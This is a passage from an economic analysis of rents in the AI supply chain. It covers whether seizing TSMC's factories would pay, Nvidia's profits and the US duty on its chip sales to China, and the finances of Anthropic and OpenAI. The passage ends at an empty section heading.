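TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips that other companies design. It earned 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9%, and China's largest foundry, SMIC, third with 5.4%. TSMC's share was 64.4% in 2024, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

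TSMC charges more per chip than its rivals, so these figures overstate its share of the chips made. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that Taiwan has 62% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, which do the computing. Stead and Hobbs give a figure of around 90%, presumably because they define "most advanced" more narrowly.

The factories are very profitable. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports revenue of $46.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than half of it net profit. At that rate TSMC makes about $95 billion in profit a year, much of it economic rent.

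China accounted for about 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2022, according to The Edge Markets, but export rules prevent it from buying the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Brooks's point about foreign investment therefore does not hold here. The Chinese government has to compare seizing the factories with making its own chips or going without the best ones.

### What the factories need from abroad

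In 2022 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force". According to Van Gerven's *TSMC chairman*, Liu's reasoning was that the factories need a constant connection with the outside world for chemicals, materials, spare parts and software to diagnose faults.

The hardest machine to replace prints circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes it. Each machine is about the size of a city bus, costs more than €200 million and needs regular servicing and updates. ASML can switch the machines off remotely, according to unnamed people quoted in Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. TNW (2024) reports that ASML reassured the Dutch government about this but declined to comment publicly.

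The shutdown might work through the software updates that ASML installs during maintenance. An occupier could refuse the updates but would also have to manage without ASML's engineers, and machines that nobody can repair will eventually stop even without a kill switch.

Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coatings that the machines print on, and some of these coatings keep for only a few months. American companies make most chip design software, and TSMC's big customers, such as Nvidia, Apple and AMD, own the designs. AI chips also need special fast memory, whose main suppliers are South Korean and American. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counts only three suppliers of this memory and finds that a single firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. That firm is TSMC, so China would at least capture that step.

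The factories' need for power would be easier to meet. Taiwan generates most of its electricity from imported gas and coal, and its gas stocks would last less than two weeks, according to *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). A blockade would stop the factories by cutting off these imports, but China could send fuel after a victory.

The engineers are harder to judge. They need wages and food, so Liberman's methods could probably bring most of them back to work. But an advanced chip goes through about a thousand steps, and small errors can ruin it. An engineer who notices a fault and says nothing is very hard to catch. China could also pay well for cooperation. The 2020 census counted almost 158,000 Taiwanese living on the mainland, many of them technical staff in manufacturing.

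Liu had good reason to say the factories would be useless to an invader, because China would have less reason to invade if it believed him. But American military academics had proposed a "broken nest" strategy, which eeNews Europe's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would make TSMC ‘not operable’, says chairman* describes as destroying the factories if China invades. This strategy would have little point if the factories were certain to stop anyway.

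### What a war would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimated how much output the world would lose in the first year of either a war between China and the United States over Taiwan or a Chinese blockade of the island.

| | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | −40% | −12.5% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. Its model assumes that trade between China and the United States stops completely, that China and America's allies put 50% tariffs on each other's goods, and that production falls in line with the supply of chips. It also assumes the war lasts a year, although Bloomberg Economics thinks it could plausibly last a few months. The model leaves out nuclear weapons and attacks on the Chinese or American homeland. The 40% figure for Taiwan is an assumption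 based on other modern wars.

China's output is around $19 trillion a year, so an 11% fall would cost it about $2.1 trillion. Recovering that would take 22 years of TSMC's profit at the current rate, even if China could run every factory from the first day.

A war without American intervention would probably be much shorter and cheaper. The German Marshall Fund study by Greitens and colleagues quotes an estimate from Rhodium Group, a research firm, that even a limited escalation would cost the world economy at least $2–3 trillion. It also lists what China has at risk, including exports worth 20% of its output and $3.1 trillion in overseas assets. But its scenario of a major war ends in a Chinese defeat with about 100,000 soldiers lost, so it can't be used to estimate what a victory would be worth.

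Brooks returned to China's dependence on trade in *Command of Commerce*, written with Ben Vagle. Their main estimate, discussed in *Steve Brooks and Ben Vagle on U.S.-China Economic Competition* (Gluck, Vagle and colleagues, 2025), is that China would lose 5 to 11 times as much as the United States if the United States and its allies cut China off together. If the United States acted alone, the losses would be much closer to equal, at least at first. In the book's scenarios, according to a review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the allies recover in the long run while China's growth slows permanently.

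In Bloomberg's war scenario, by contrast, China's percentage loss is less than twice America's. Much of the difference probably comes from chips, because cutting off China leaves Taiwan's factories working for everyone else, while a war over Taiwan stops them.

*On Day One* (Bromley and Freymann, 2024) proposes planning the allied response in advance and in public, so that China expects to end up poor and isolated even if it wins. But the allies would have to persuade China that they would carry out the plan despite the great harm to themselves.

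These estimates suggest that China would be foolish to invade for TSMC's profits, but it might still invade for other reasons. Its claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry. In the German Marshall Fund study's chapter on China's economy, the economists Logan Wright and Charlie Vest doubt that economic costs alone would stop leaders who had already decided on a major war.

### Customers with nowhere else to go

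Brooks expected customers to abandon a captured factory because they could usually find another supplier. Buyers of car transmissions can do this fairly easily, but Nvidia cannot move most of its orders away from TSMC because no other company has enough capacity to make its best chips.

Brooks himself wrote that a conqueror who captures an important stage of production can demand a high price until buyers find a substitute. China could offer to supply Western companies with chips if their governments keep the chipmaking machines running. The Netherlands would then have to choose between repairing machines for an aggressor and helping to keep its allies short of chips for years.

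Europe's carmakers, phone companies and data centres would want it to accept. ASML would lose service income if it refused, but chip users would lose far more. Akimitsu notes that a critical input is usually a small part of the final product's cost, so losing it does more damage than paying a higher price. Chip buyers therefore have a strong reason to pay.

China would have less bargaining power if other countries had more leading-edge factories. TSMC is building some in the United States, but its rising market share suggests that the world has become more dependent on it since 2024. China would also have to keep its promises, since the other side could stop servicing the machines whenever a shipment didn't arrive.

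Older chips might give China a more reliable income. Taiwan has about 31% of the world's capacity for less advanced chips and mainland China has 32%, according to Bloomberg. With both, China would control roughly three-fifths of the supply of chips for products such as cars and household electronics. Making these chips does not require EUV machines, and China could replace more of the imported equipment and materials itself. Buyers would pay more until other countries built new factories, unless sanctions kept them from buying.

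### Denying chips to a rival

A Chinese government might care less about running the factories than about stopping the United States from using them. Bloomberg Economics assumes that in a war, China would also stop exporting its own chips. Production of advanced electronics outside China would fall by 75%, while factories in China would have about 30% fewer chips. If each side had been producing 100 units, China would produce 70 and the rest of the world 25, raising China's share from 50% to 74%.

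But the same war would shrink China's whole economy by more than America's, even as China gained on America in electronics. A bigger share of electronics would bring in money only if China could later turn it into sales.

Cutting off Taiwan's chips would also take time to erode America's lead in AI. The chips already in American data centres would keep running, and American companies own most of the world's supply. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and doubles it every year, while China has 10 and grows its stock by 50% a year. After three years the United States would have 800 and China about 34. If the loss of Taiwan stopped American growth completely but left Chinese growth unchanged, the gap would narrow to 100 against 34, and the United States would still have about three times as much compute as China.

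The assumptions in this example favour China, because in practice factories in the United States and South Korea would keep producing some chips, and China would lose the chips it buys from Taiwan. But old chips wear out, so American compute might shrink.

China could deny others the chips without controlling the factories. It could destroy them with missiles or cut them off with a blockade, and avoid the expense of occupying Taiwan. Denial is therefore a possible motive for war, but it doesn't make owning the factories profitable.

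Taiwan's location could give China another relative gain, which wouldn't depend on TSMC. Metz and Sand (2023) describe a dispute about whether holding the island would shift the military balance in the western Pacific in China's favour or help China only modestly.

### China's own supply chain

Captured factories become easier for China to use as it learns to make the parts and materials they need. Akimitsu finds that production of critical minerals is concentrated because of where companies built refineries, not where the minerals lie. Governments can therefore shift production with enough investment. China has been trying to shift chipmaking in the same way.

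SMIC's progress so far looks mixed. Its revenue grew by 16% in 2025, but the market grew faster, so its share fell from 5.7% to 5.3%, according to Evertiq. In the second quarter of 2026, its sales rose by 20% from the previous quarter. Revenue is only a rough measure of progress, though, because SMIC could make great technical advances on a few cutting-edge chips and still earn most of its money from older ones.

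China would also have less reason to seize Taiwan if it could build its own EUV machines, because it could put them in new factories on the mainland and hire the engineers it needed. Captured factories would be most useful while China could repair foreign machines but not yet build its own. It might learn to repair them fairly early, because engineers can learn a lot by taking a machine apart, and if China captured many machines, it could strip some for spare parts.

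Replacing imports would not make China safe from sanctions either. Wright and Vest argue that China is depending less on foreign inputs but more on foreign buyers, because demand at home is weak. Even if China made all its own chips, it could still lose the export markets that keep its factories busy.

### Which inputs, and for how long

Brooks's argument depends only on inputs that the factory needs continually and that China cannot replace, above all the maintenance of EUV machines. A conqueror can replace fuel, ordinary chemicals and even some customers, since Chinese companies would readily send their own designs to TSMC's factories. It can also keep using stolen designs and copied design software without their owners' help, although these gradually become outdated.

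An embargo on these inputs can work only if they come from outside the conqueror's reach, but it doesn't require many suppliers. It is easier to hold one Dutch company to an embargo than twenty companies in twenty countries, any of which might break it. For the chips themselves, more suppliers would help. If many countries could make chips, customers could refuse to buy from the conqueror, as Brooks expected.

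The length of the interruption matters because chip factories lose value quickly. TSMC spent over $40 billion on factories and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, and a conqueror would have to keep spending on that scale to stay at the forefront of chipmaking. In a hypothetical case, a captured factory could earn 100 in its first year, but without new investment, its potential earnings fall by 30% every year, whether it is running or idle.

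| Years idle after capture | Total later earnings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 333 |
| 2 | 163 |
| 6 | 39 |

If the conquest costs 150, it still makes a small profit if the factories sit idle for two years, but a large loss if they sit idle for six. The real decline might be slower, since chips made with technology older than the 7-nanometre generation bring in about a fifth of TSMC's wafer revenue.

The allies would therefore have to withhold repairs and parts until the seized factories were no longer worth much, or until the allies' own new factories could replace them. A new leading-edge factory takes several years to build and bring up to full production, and the allies would be short of chips themselves for most of that time.

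## Nvidia's chips: the firm's profit and the government's levy

TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, but its customer Nvidia, which designs them and owns no chip factories, earns far more from them. In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. That profit was more than two and a half times TSMC's latest quarterly profit. The US government decides which foreigners may buy these chips, and since August 2025 it has tried to take a share of what Chinese buyers pay. Based on the sales Nvidia has reported, that share can't have totaled much more than $0.6 billion.

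### What Nvidia earns

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8%. Out of every $100 of sales, about $25 went on production and $8 on research, sales and administration, leaving $67 of operating profit. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in early 2026. That figure partly reflects Nvidia's high prices, and it may give little weight to the chips that companies such as Google design for their own use.

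Only some of the profit is rent. The chips sold in the quarter cost about $29 billion to make. At a gross margin of 50%, closer to what its rival AMD earns, Nvidia would have sold them for $58 billion, so its stronger position may have been worth around $57 billion. That estimate is generous, because some of the money repays years of risky research and some comes from a shortage. If Nvidia had charged less while chips were scarce, cloud companies could have charged their own customers more and kept the difference.

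Most of the gain goes to people who don't run Nvidia. The company paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in the quarter through dividends and share buybacks. Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and ran it for 33 years, owned only a few percent of the shares. He lost control of the company when he left, five days before it announced these results, but kept his claim on its profits.

### Where the rent comes from

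Nvidia's software makes it expensive to switch to another supplier. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a free set of programming tools that works only on its own chips, and AI researchers have been writing programs with it ever since. Suppose a company can buy the computing power it needs from Nvidia for 100 or from a rival for 70. If rewriting its programs costs 20 and the delay costs another 15, switching to the rival would cost it 105 in total, so Nvidia can charge up to 35 more than the rival before this customer leaves.

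Nvidia also releases better chips before its competitors can match the old ones. Its newest system, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Large cloud companies had the machines running within about a month, half the time the previous generation took. A data centre that gets more computing from the same electricity can pay more for its chips, so even a year's lead is valuable when power is short.

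The third source is supply. Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion worth of components and manufacturing capacity from TSMC, the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, and others. Six months earlier, the total was $119 billion. A rival with an equally good chip design would still need manufacturing capacity and memory, and Nvidia has already reserved a great deal of both. These orders also encourage suppliers to build new plants, so they don't simply take capacity away from competitors.

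In the account used for conquests, such promises are a cost of holding. They total more than three times the $120.1 billion profit Nvidia made in its previous financial year, and it will owe most of the money even if demand falls. Nvidia lost money this way in 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip designed to satisfy the export rules for China. The company had to write off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and orders with suppliers, as NZ Herald's *Why Nvidia's dominance faces new challenges despite strong earnings* reports.

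Nvidia also takes on risk to keep its customers buying. Tom's Hardware counts up to $118 billion in guarantees, most of it for a data centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. If the tenants can't pay, Nvidia will have to cover the payments it guaranteed, which will use up some of today's profit.

### What could reduce it

The largest buyers have the strongest reason to design their own chips, because they can spread the design cost over more of them. In a hypothetical case, a design team and its software cost $3 billion a year, and making a chip in-house costs half of what Nvidia charges for the same computing power. A company that spends $20 billion a year on Nvidia's chips would then save $7 billion a year by replacing them all, while one that spends $4 billion would lose $1 billion.

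Google has used its own AI chips since 2015, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have their own too. Nvidia's sales to the biggest cloud companies still rose by 71% in a year, but its sales to other data centre customers rose by 195%. The biggest cloud companies' share of Nvidia's data centre revenue therefore fell from about 69% to 56%. These companies may be replacing Nvidia's chips with their own, or newer customers may be growing from a smaller base. When an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to compete with such chips, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, largely avoided the question.

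Suppliers can take some of the rent too. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the next quarter because components have become more expensive while it honours prices already agreed with customers. On expected revenue of $130 billion, production would cost about $4 billion more than at the old margin. Nvidia plans to raise its prices next year, which would pass part of the increase on to customers. TSMC and the few memory makers are hard to replace, so they could presumably ask for more. But they also want Nvidia's large orders, and Nvidia sometimes pays in advance for their new factories.

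Antitrust law has cost Nvidia little so far. In the United States, a company that became dominant by making a better product may charge high prices, but it may not punish customers for buying from rivals. News organisations reported in 2024 that the Justice Department was looking into complaints that Nvidia had done this. China's market regulator announced in September 2025 that, in its preliminary view, Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law after buying the networking company Mellanox. China and the United States were negotiating over trade at the time, so the announcement may have been partly intended to put pressure on Washington.

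### An export charge in the form of an import duty

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, mainly to limit China's military and AI development. After the government tightened the rules for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company couldn't ship $2.5 billion worth of them that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion in sales the next. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales to China in return for being allowed to resume them.

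This arrangement had a weak legal basis. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law doesn't allow the government to charge for considering a licence application. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet issued a regulation to put the deal into effect.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, in return for 25%. The following month his administration turned this into an import duty, as HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* explains. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips would normally have no reason to enter the United States on the way to China. The administration used separate rules to bring them in and tax them:

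1. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider exports of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that they would refuse.
2. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips first. Officials still presume that they will refuse shipments to China from other countries, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), so a Taiwanese chip has to pass through America.
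3. A presidential proclamation, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), put a 25% duty on such chips when they enter the country. It exempts chips for American data centres, among other domestic uses.
4. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods that they send abroad again. The proclamation rules this out, as Livingston's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) points out.

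In practice, the duty therefore falls mainly on re-exported chips. Trump described it as "making 25 per cent of the sale", according to Finance News Network's *US Imposes Tariff on Semiconductor Imports*.

The proclamation relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president tax imports that threaten national security. Many of Trump's other tariffs relied on an emergency powers law. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law does not authorise tariffs. The government had to start repaying importers, but it still collects duties under Section 232.

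Nvidia had good reason to accept the duty. If a chip sells for 100 and costs 25 to make, a duty of 25 leaves the company with 50, while a ban leaves it with nothing. Nvidia might also pass the duty on to its Chinese customers if they needed the chips badly enough. Washington and Nvidia had agreed on the duty, but the Chinese government also had to approve the sales.

### What the government collected

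Beijing kept most of the chips out. Jacobs reports in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips* that, according to people quoted in the *Financial Times*, Chinese customs officers delayed or refused shipments of the H200 around the time the duty began. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had already said in December, days after the president announced the sales, that China was rejecting the chip. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress on 14 July that "very few" had been shipped under the new licences.

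In August, China eased its restrictions slightly and let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped these shipments.

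| Period | Rate | Reported sales to China | Most the levy could raise on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter to October 2025 | 15% | About $50 million of H20s | $7.5 million |
| January to mid-July 2026 | 25% | "Trivial" | Very little |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 25% | $2.4 billion | $600 million |

The first sales figure comes from VectorShift, a site that summarises companies' results. The government may not have collected anything on those sales, since it had never formalised the 15% arrangement.

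The $600 million is also probably too high. Financial Express (2026) notes that the $2.4 billion covers every licensed product in Nvidia's Hopper generation, but the duty applies only to chips above certain performance thresholds. Customs officers also charge the duty on the value declared when a chip enters the United States, which can be lower than its final price in China.

Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, drawing on Reuters, gives a figure that doesn't fit these: around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At $2.4 billion, that many chips would be worth only $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not counted most of them in the $2.4 billion, or the estimate of the stock is wrong. If all 600,000 had entered the United States at a declared value of $20,000 each, the duty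 would have been $3 billion, whether or not China let them in.

The Treasury's monthly statements don't show how much, if anything, chip duties raised, because they combine them with all other customs revenue. Gross customs duties came to $317.8 billion in the 2026 financial year (Baranovsky 2026, *Charted*). A payment of $600 million would be about 0.2% of that.

The government collects much more from Nvidia through ordinary taxes than through the duty on its sales to China. In the latest quarter Nvidia's net profit was $12.2 billion lower than its operating profit. Income tax probably accounts for most of the difference, although some of that tax goes to other countries. The whole difference is about twenty times the most the duty could have raised on the quarter's reported sales to China.

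Banning sales costs the government some of that tax. If half of the $10.5 billion in H20 sales that Nvidia lost or expected to lose in 2025 had been taxable profit, the federal rate of 21% would have brought in $1.1 billion. A government that wants to slow down China's army may consider that loss reasonable.

### Weaponized interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that governments get this kind of power over trade because international networks tend to become centralised. Banks join the payment system that other banks already use, and programmers learn the tools that other programmers know. A few hubs end up handling most of the traffic, and a government with legal authority over a hub can use it against other countries.

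Farrell and Newman describe two ways of doing this. One is to watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained records from SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that banks use to send one another payment instructions. The other, which they call the chokepoint effect, is to cut someone off from the hub. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and Europe, and Iran found it much harder to get paid for its oil.

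A government can use a hub on its territory only if its laws and officials allow it to, and some governments have the companies but not the legal powers. The United States has both for AI chips. Nvidia is an American company, and American export rules can also apply to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology. Licence conditions require Chinese buyers to screen their own customers, which gives officials some information about who uses the chips. On 16 November 2026 the government issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's chips in foreign data centres.

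Angell thought interdependence protected countries, because each would hurt itself by harming the others. Farrell and Newman's argument applies when one side would be hurt much more than the other. China could not buy another chip as good as Nvidia's, while Nvidia had plenty of other customers. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year even though it sold very little to China.

The theory is about coercion and doesn't imply that the government will make money. A government earns nothing by cutting a customer off, and it earns money by charging for access only if the customer keeps buying. A customer that has just been cut off has good reason to doubt that access will last. The United States wanted China to depend on American chips enough to pay extra for them, but it had shown that it might withdraw them at any time.

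Nvidia had a much easier task because it could charge high prices to customers all over the world, who mostly expected to keep receiving chips and whose governments wanted them to buy. The government taxed only exports to China, which made up about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter. A similar charge on all of Nvidia's customers would have raised much more, but mostly from the American data centres the administration was trying to encourage.

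### Chinese substitutes

A charge or a threat can make it worthwhile to build a substitute that would otherwise be too expensive. Suppose a Chinese company can buy an American chip for 100, while the same computing power from Chinese chips costs 130. A 25% duty that the seller passes on raises the American price to 125, still below 130. But if there is also a one in ten chance that Washington will cut off support for the chip, which would cost the company 60, the expected loss adds 6. That brings the American chip's expected cost to 131, making the Chinese chips the better choice.

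The Chinese government has further reasons to prefer local chips. Each order gives a Chinese chipmaker money for research and helps it find faults, and each programmer who learns to use its chips makes them more useful to everyone else. Any one buyer gets only a small part of this benefit, so it may sensibly buy from Nvidia anyway. The government can therefore gain from blocking imports that Chinese companies want.

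Huang used this argument against the export ban in May 2025, saying that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market*). He was hardly neutral, since he valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. A 25% charge on sales of that size would have brought the government $12.5 billion a year.

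By August 2026 domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market, according to James. Their dominance probably makes them look better than they are, because local chips can win easily when the government blocks foreign ones. China also wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted exports, so it isn't clear how much of the industry's growth the restrictions caused.

Chinese companies still seem to want Nvidia's chips. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before Nvidia stopped shipping them, although the H200 is two generations old. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the new rule against renting chips abroad "sets everyone back in China". The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* also describes a recent study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese AI models suggesting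 their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy. If the study is right, Chinese developers thought these chips were worth the trouble of getting around the ban.

A ban on Nvidia's chips creates customers for Chinese ones, but American controls on chipmaking machines make it harder for Chinese factories to serve those customers. Without machines from ASML, the factories have trouble making enough good chips. The United States may therefore keep its advantage for some years, but it would still have difficulty earning money from it in China, because Beijing accepts slower AI development in order to depend less on the United States.

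It isn't clear who ended the sales in November. Kress gave no reason, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes, and didn't say whether sales might resume. Beijing was still restricting imports, while members of Congress from both parties were pressing Nvidia over China's access to its chips. Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls the same day it announced the halt.

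### The stake in Intel

In August 2025, the same month as the 15% deal, the US government agreed to take a 9.9% stake in Intel, an American chipmaker that had lost $18.8 billion the year before. The government would pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares, at $20.47 each. The money came from grants and a defence programme that the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out.

Intel's shares were worth about $37 at the end of 2025, so the stake was worth around $16 billion. That is a paper gain of about $7 billion, more than ten times the most that the duty could have raised on Nvidia's reported sales to China. Each $10 rise or fall in the share price changes the stake's value by $4.3 billion.

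If the government would otherwise have kept the $8.9 billion, it gained about $7 billion. If it would have given Intel the money for nothing, as Congress had intended for most of it, it gained the whole $16 billion, minus the value of its rights to a share of certain profits, which it gave up in the deal.

Some of this came from Intel's other shareholders. The shares were trading at $24.80 when the two sides announced the deal, so Intel gave the government stock worth $10.7 billion for money it had largely expected to get for free. Intel did get the money sooner and with fewer conditions. But two weeks earlier Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, and the company needed the government's goodwill. The purchase was a form of extraction to the extent that Intel didn't dare refuse it.

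China can't cancel this gain by blocking chips at the border, although it can hurt Intel, which sells many of its processors there. The larger risk is that Intel fails to catch up with TSMC and taxpayers lose money along with the other shareholders. The US government could probably raise the value of its shares by pressing companies to use Intel's factories or by imposing duties on competitors' chips. But Intel's American customers might then pay more for worse chips, and their losses could easily exceed the government's gain.

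## OpenAI and Anthropic: whether leading the AI market pays

Much of Nvidia's revenue comes, directly or through cloud companies, from firms that train AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both spend heavily to stay ahead of each other and of Google. But a company can keep little of the value of what it invents, because customers may pay far less than the invention is worth to them and suppliers may raise their prices.

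### What innovators have usually kept

In 2004 the American economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. His paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, covered all business outside farming and counted only profits above a normal return on capital.

Nordhaus compared productivity with prices across industries and found that almost all of the savings from cheaper production went to buyers through lower prices. If innovators had kept the savings, prices would have fallen no faster in industries with rapid productivity growth than in others. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the benefit at first, and that this share shrank by about a fifth each year as competitors copied them, patents expired and newer products replaced theirs.

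Suppose an invention saves the economy 100 a year. The inventor keeps 7 in the first year, 5.6 in the second and 4.5 in the third, and customers still benefit long after the inventor's share has shrunk to almost nothing. If we discount future years at 9%, the inventor keeps about 2.2% of the total.

This is an average, and some companies, such as Microsoft, did much better. Anthropic's prospectus cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If that figure is roughly comparable to Nordhaus's measure of benefit, 2.2% of it is still $495 billion, shared among everyone who contributed to the technology. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia alone would make that much profit in under two years. So either the AI industry is keeping more than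 innovators usually do, or the benefits will be much larger than IDC expects, as Anthropic thinks they probably will.

### What the two companies earn and spend

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue grew 46% in the third quarter, to about $17 billion, after more than doubling in the second.

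Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), about $94.3 billion of this was a non-cash charge, mostly for notes that investors could exchange for shares. For example, an investor might lend a company $100 with the right to take ten shares instead of repayment. If the share price rises from $10 to $50, the investor's claim is worth $500, and the company must record a $400 loss without having paid anyone. The existing shareholders give up shares for less than they are now worth, but the shares they keep are worth five times as much as before.

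The operating result leaves out such financing charges. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Its operating margin in the third quarter was −3%, which implies a loss of about $0.5 billion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, considers the company profitable in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He points to a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half and calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Anthropic seems to have been roughly breaking even.

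Anthropic's future bills are much larger. It has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and much of it runs through 2045. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion that year, too little to cover those bills even before it paid its staff. It has enough cash to cover a shortfall for a while, but the plan depends on sales continuing to grow quickly.

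OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less reliable. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Bloomberg reported in the same month that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that the company had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on data centres over eight years. Microsoft, which owned between a quarter and a third of OpenAI, has to record its share of OpenAI's results, and this reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. OpenAI therefore probably lost around $10 billion in those three months, though some of that may have been accounting charges.

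| | Anthropic (company filings) | OpenAI | Basis for OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue at the latest rate | About $68 billion | Close to $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Latest known loss | About $0.5 billion in a quarter, before financing charges | Around $10 billion in a quarter of 2025 | Calculated from Microsoft's accounts |
| Compute commitments | $900.9 billion, much of it running through 2045 | About $1.4 trillion over eight years | Statement by Altman in 2025 |

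### Who owns the gain in share prices

A company's owners can become rich long before it makes a profit. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) valued the company at about $2 trillion, apparently using the higher opening price and counting shares that Anthropic had promised but not yet issued. At the closing price, the shares outstanding were worth about $1.3 trillion.

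These prices depend on profits that Anthropic hasn't made. A 5% annual return on $1.3 trillion would require about $65 billion in annual profit, almost as much as Anthropic's current revenue. If the profits never come, early investors who have sold will still be rich, but their gains will have come from the people who bought their shares rather than from leading the market.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and his six co-founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. A special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust chooses most of the board, though Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule it with the employees' support. The founders therefore have a lot of control but would bear only about a tenth of the loss if they gave up company profit for another aim, such as safety or influence.

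Some of the other owners are also suppliers. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, AMD and Micron bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one. As owners, these companies share any large profits Anthropic makes from compute, and even if it makes none, they may still have sold it a lot of chips and data centre capacity. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the publicly offered shares for ordinary investors, but that is at most about 1.5% of the company.

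When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27%, the non-profit foundation that controls the company held about 26%, and employees and other investors held the rest. New investors have reduced these percentages since then. Altman received no shares in the reorganisation.

### Why a lead wears off

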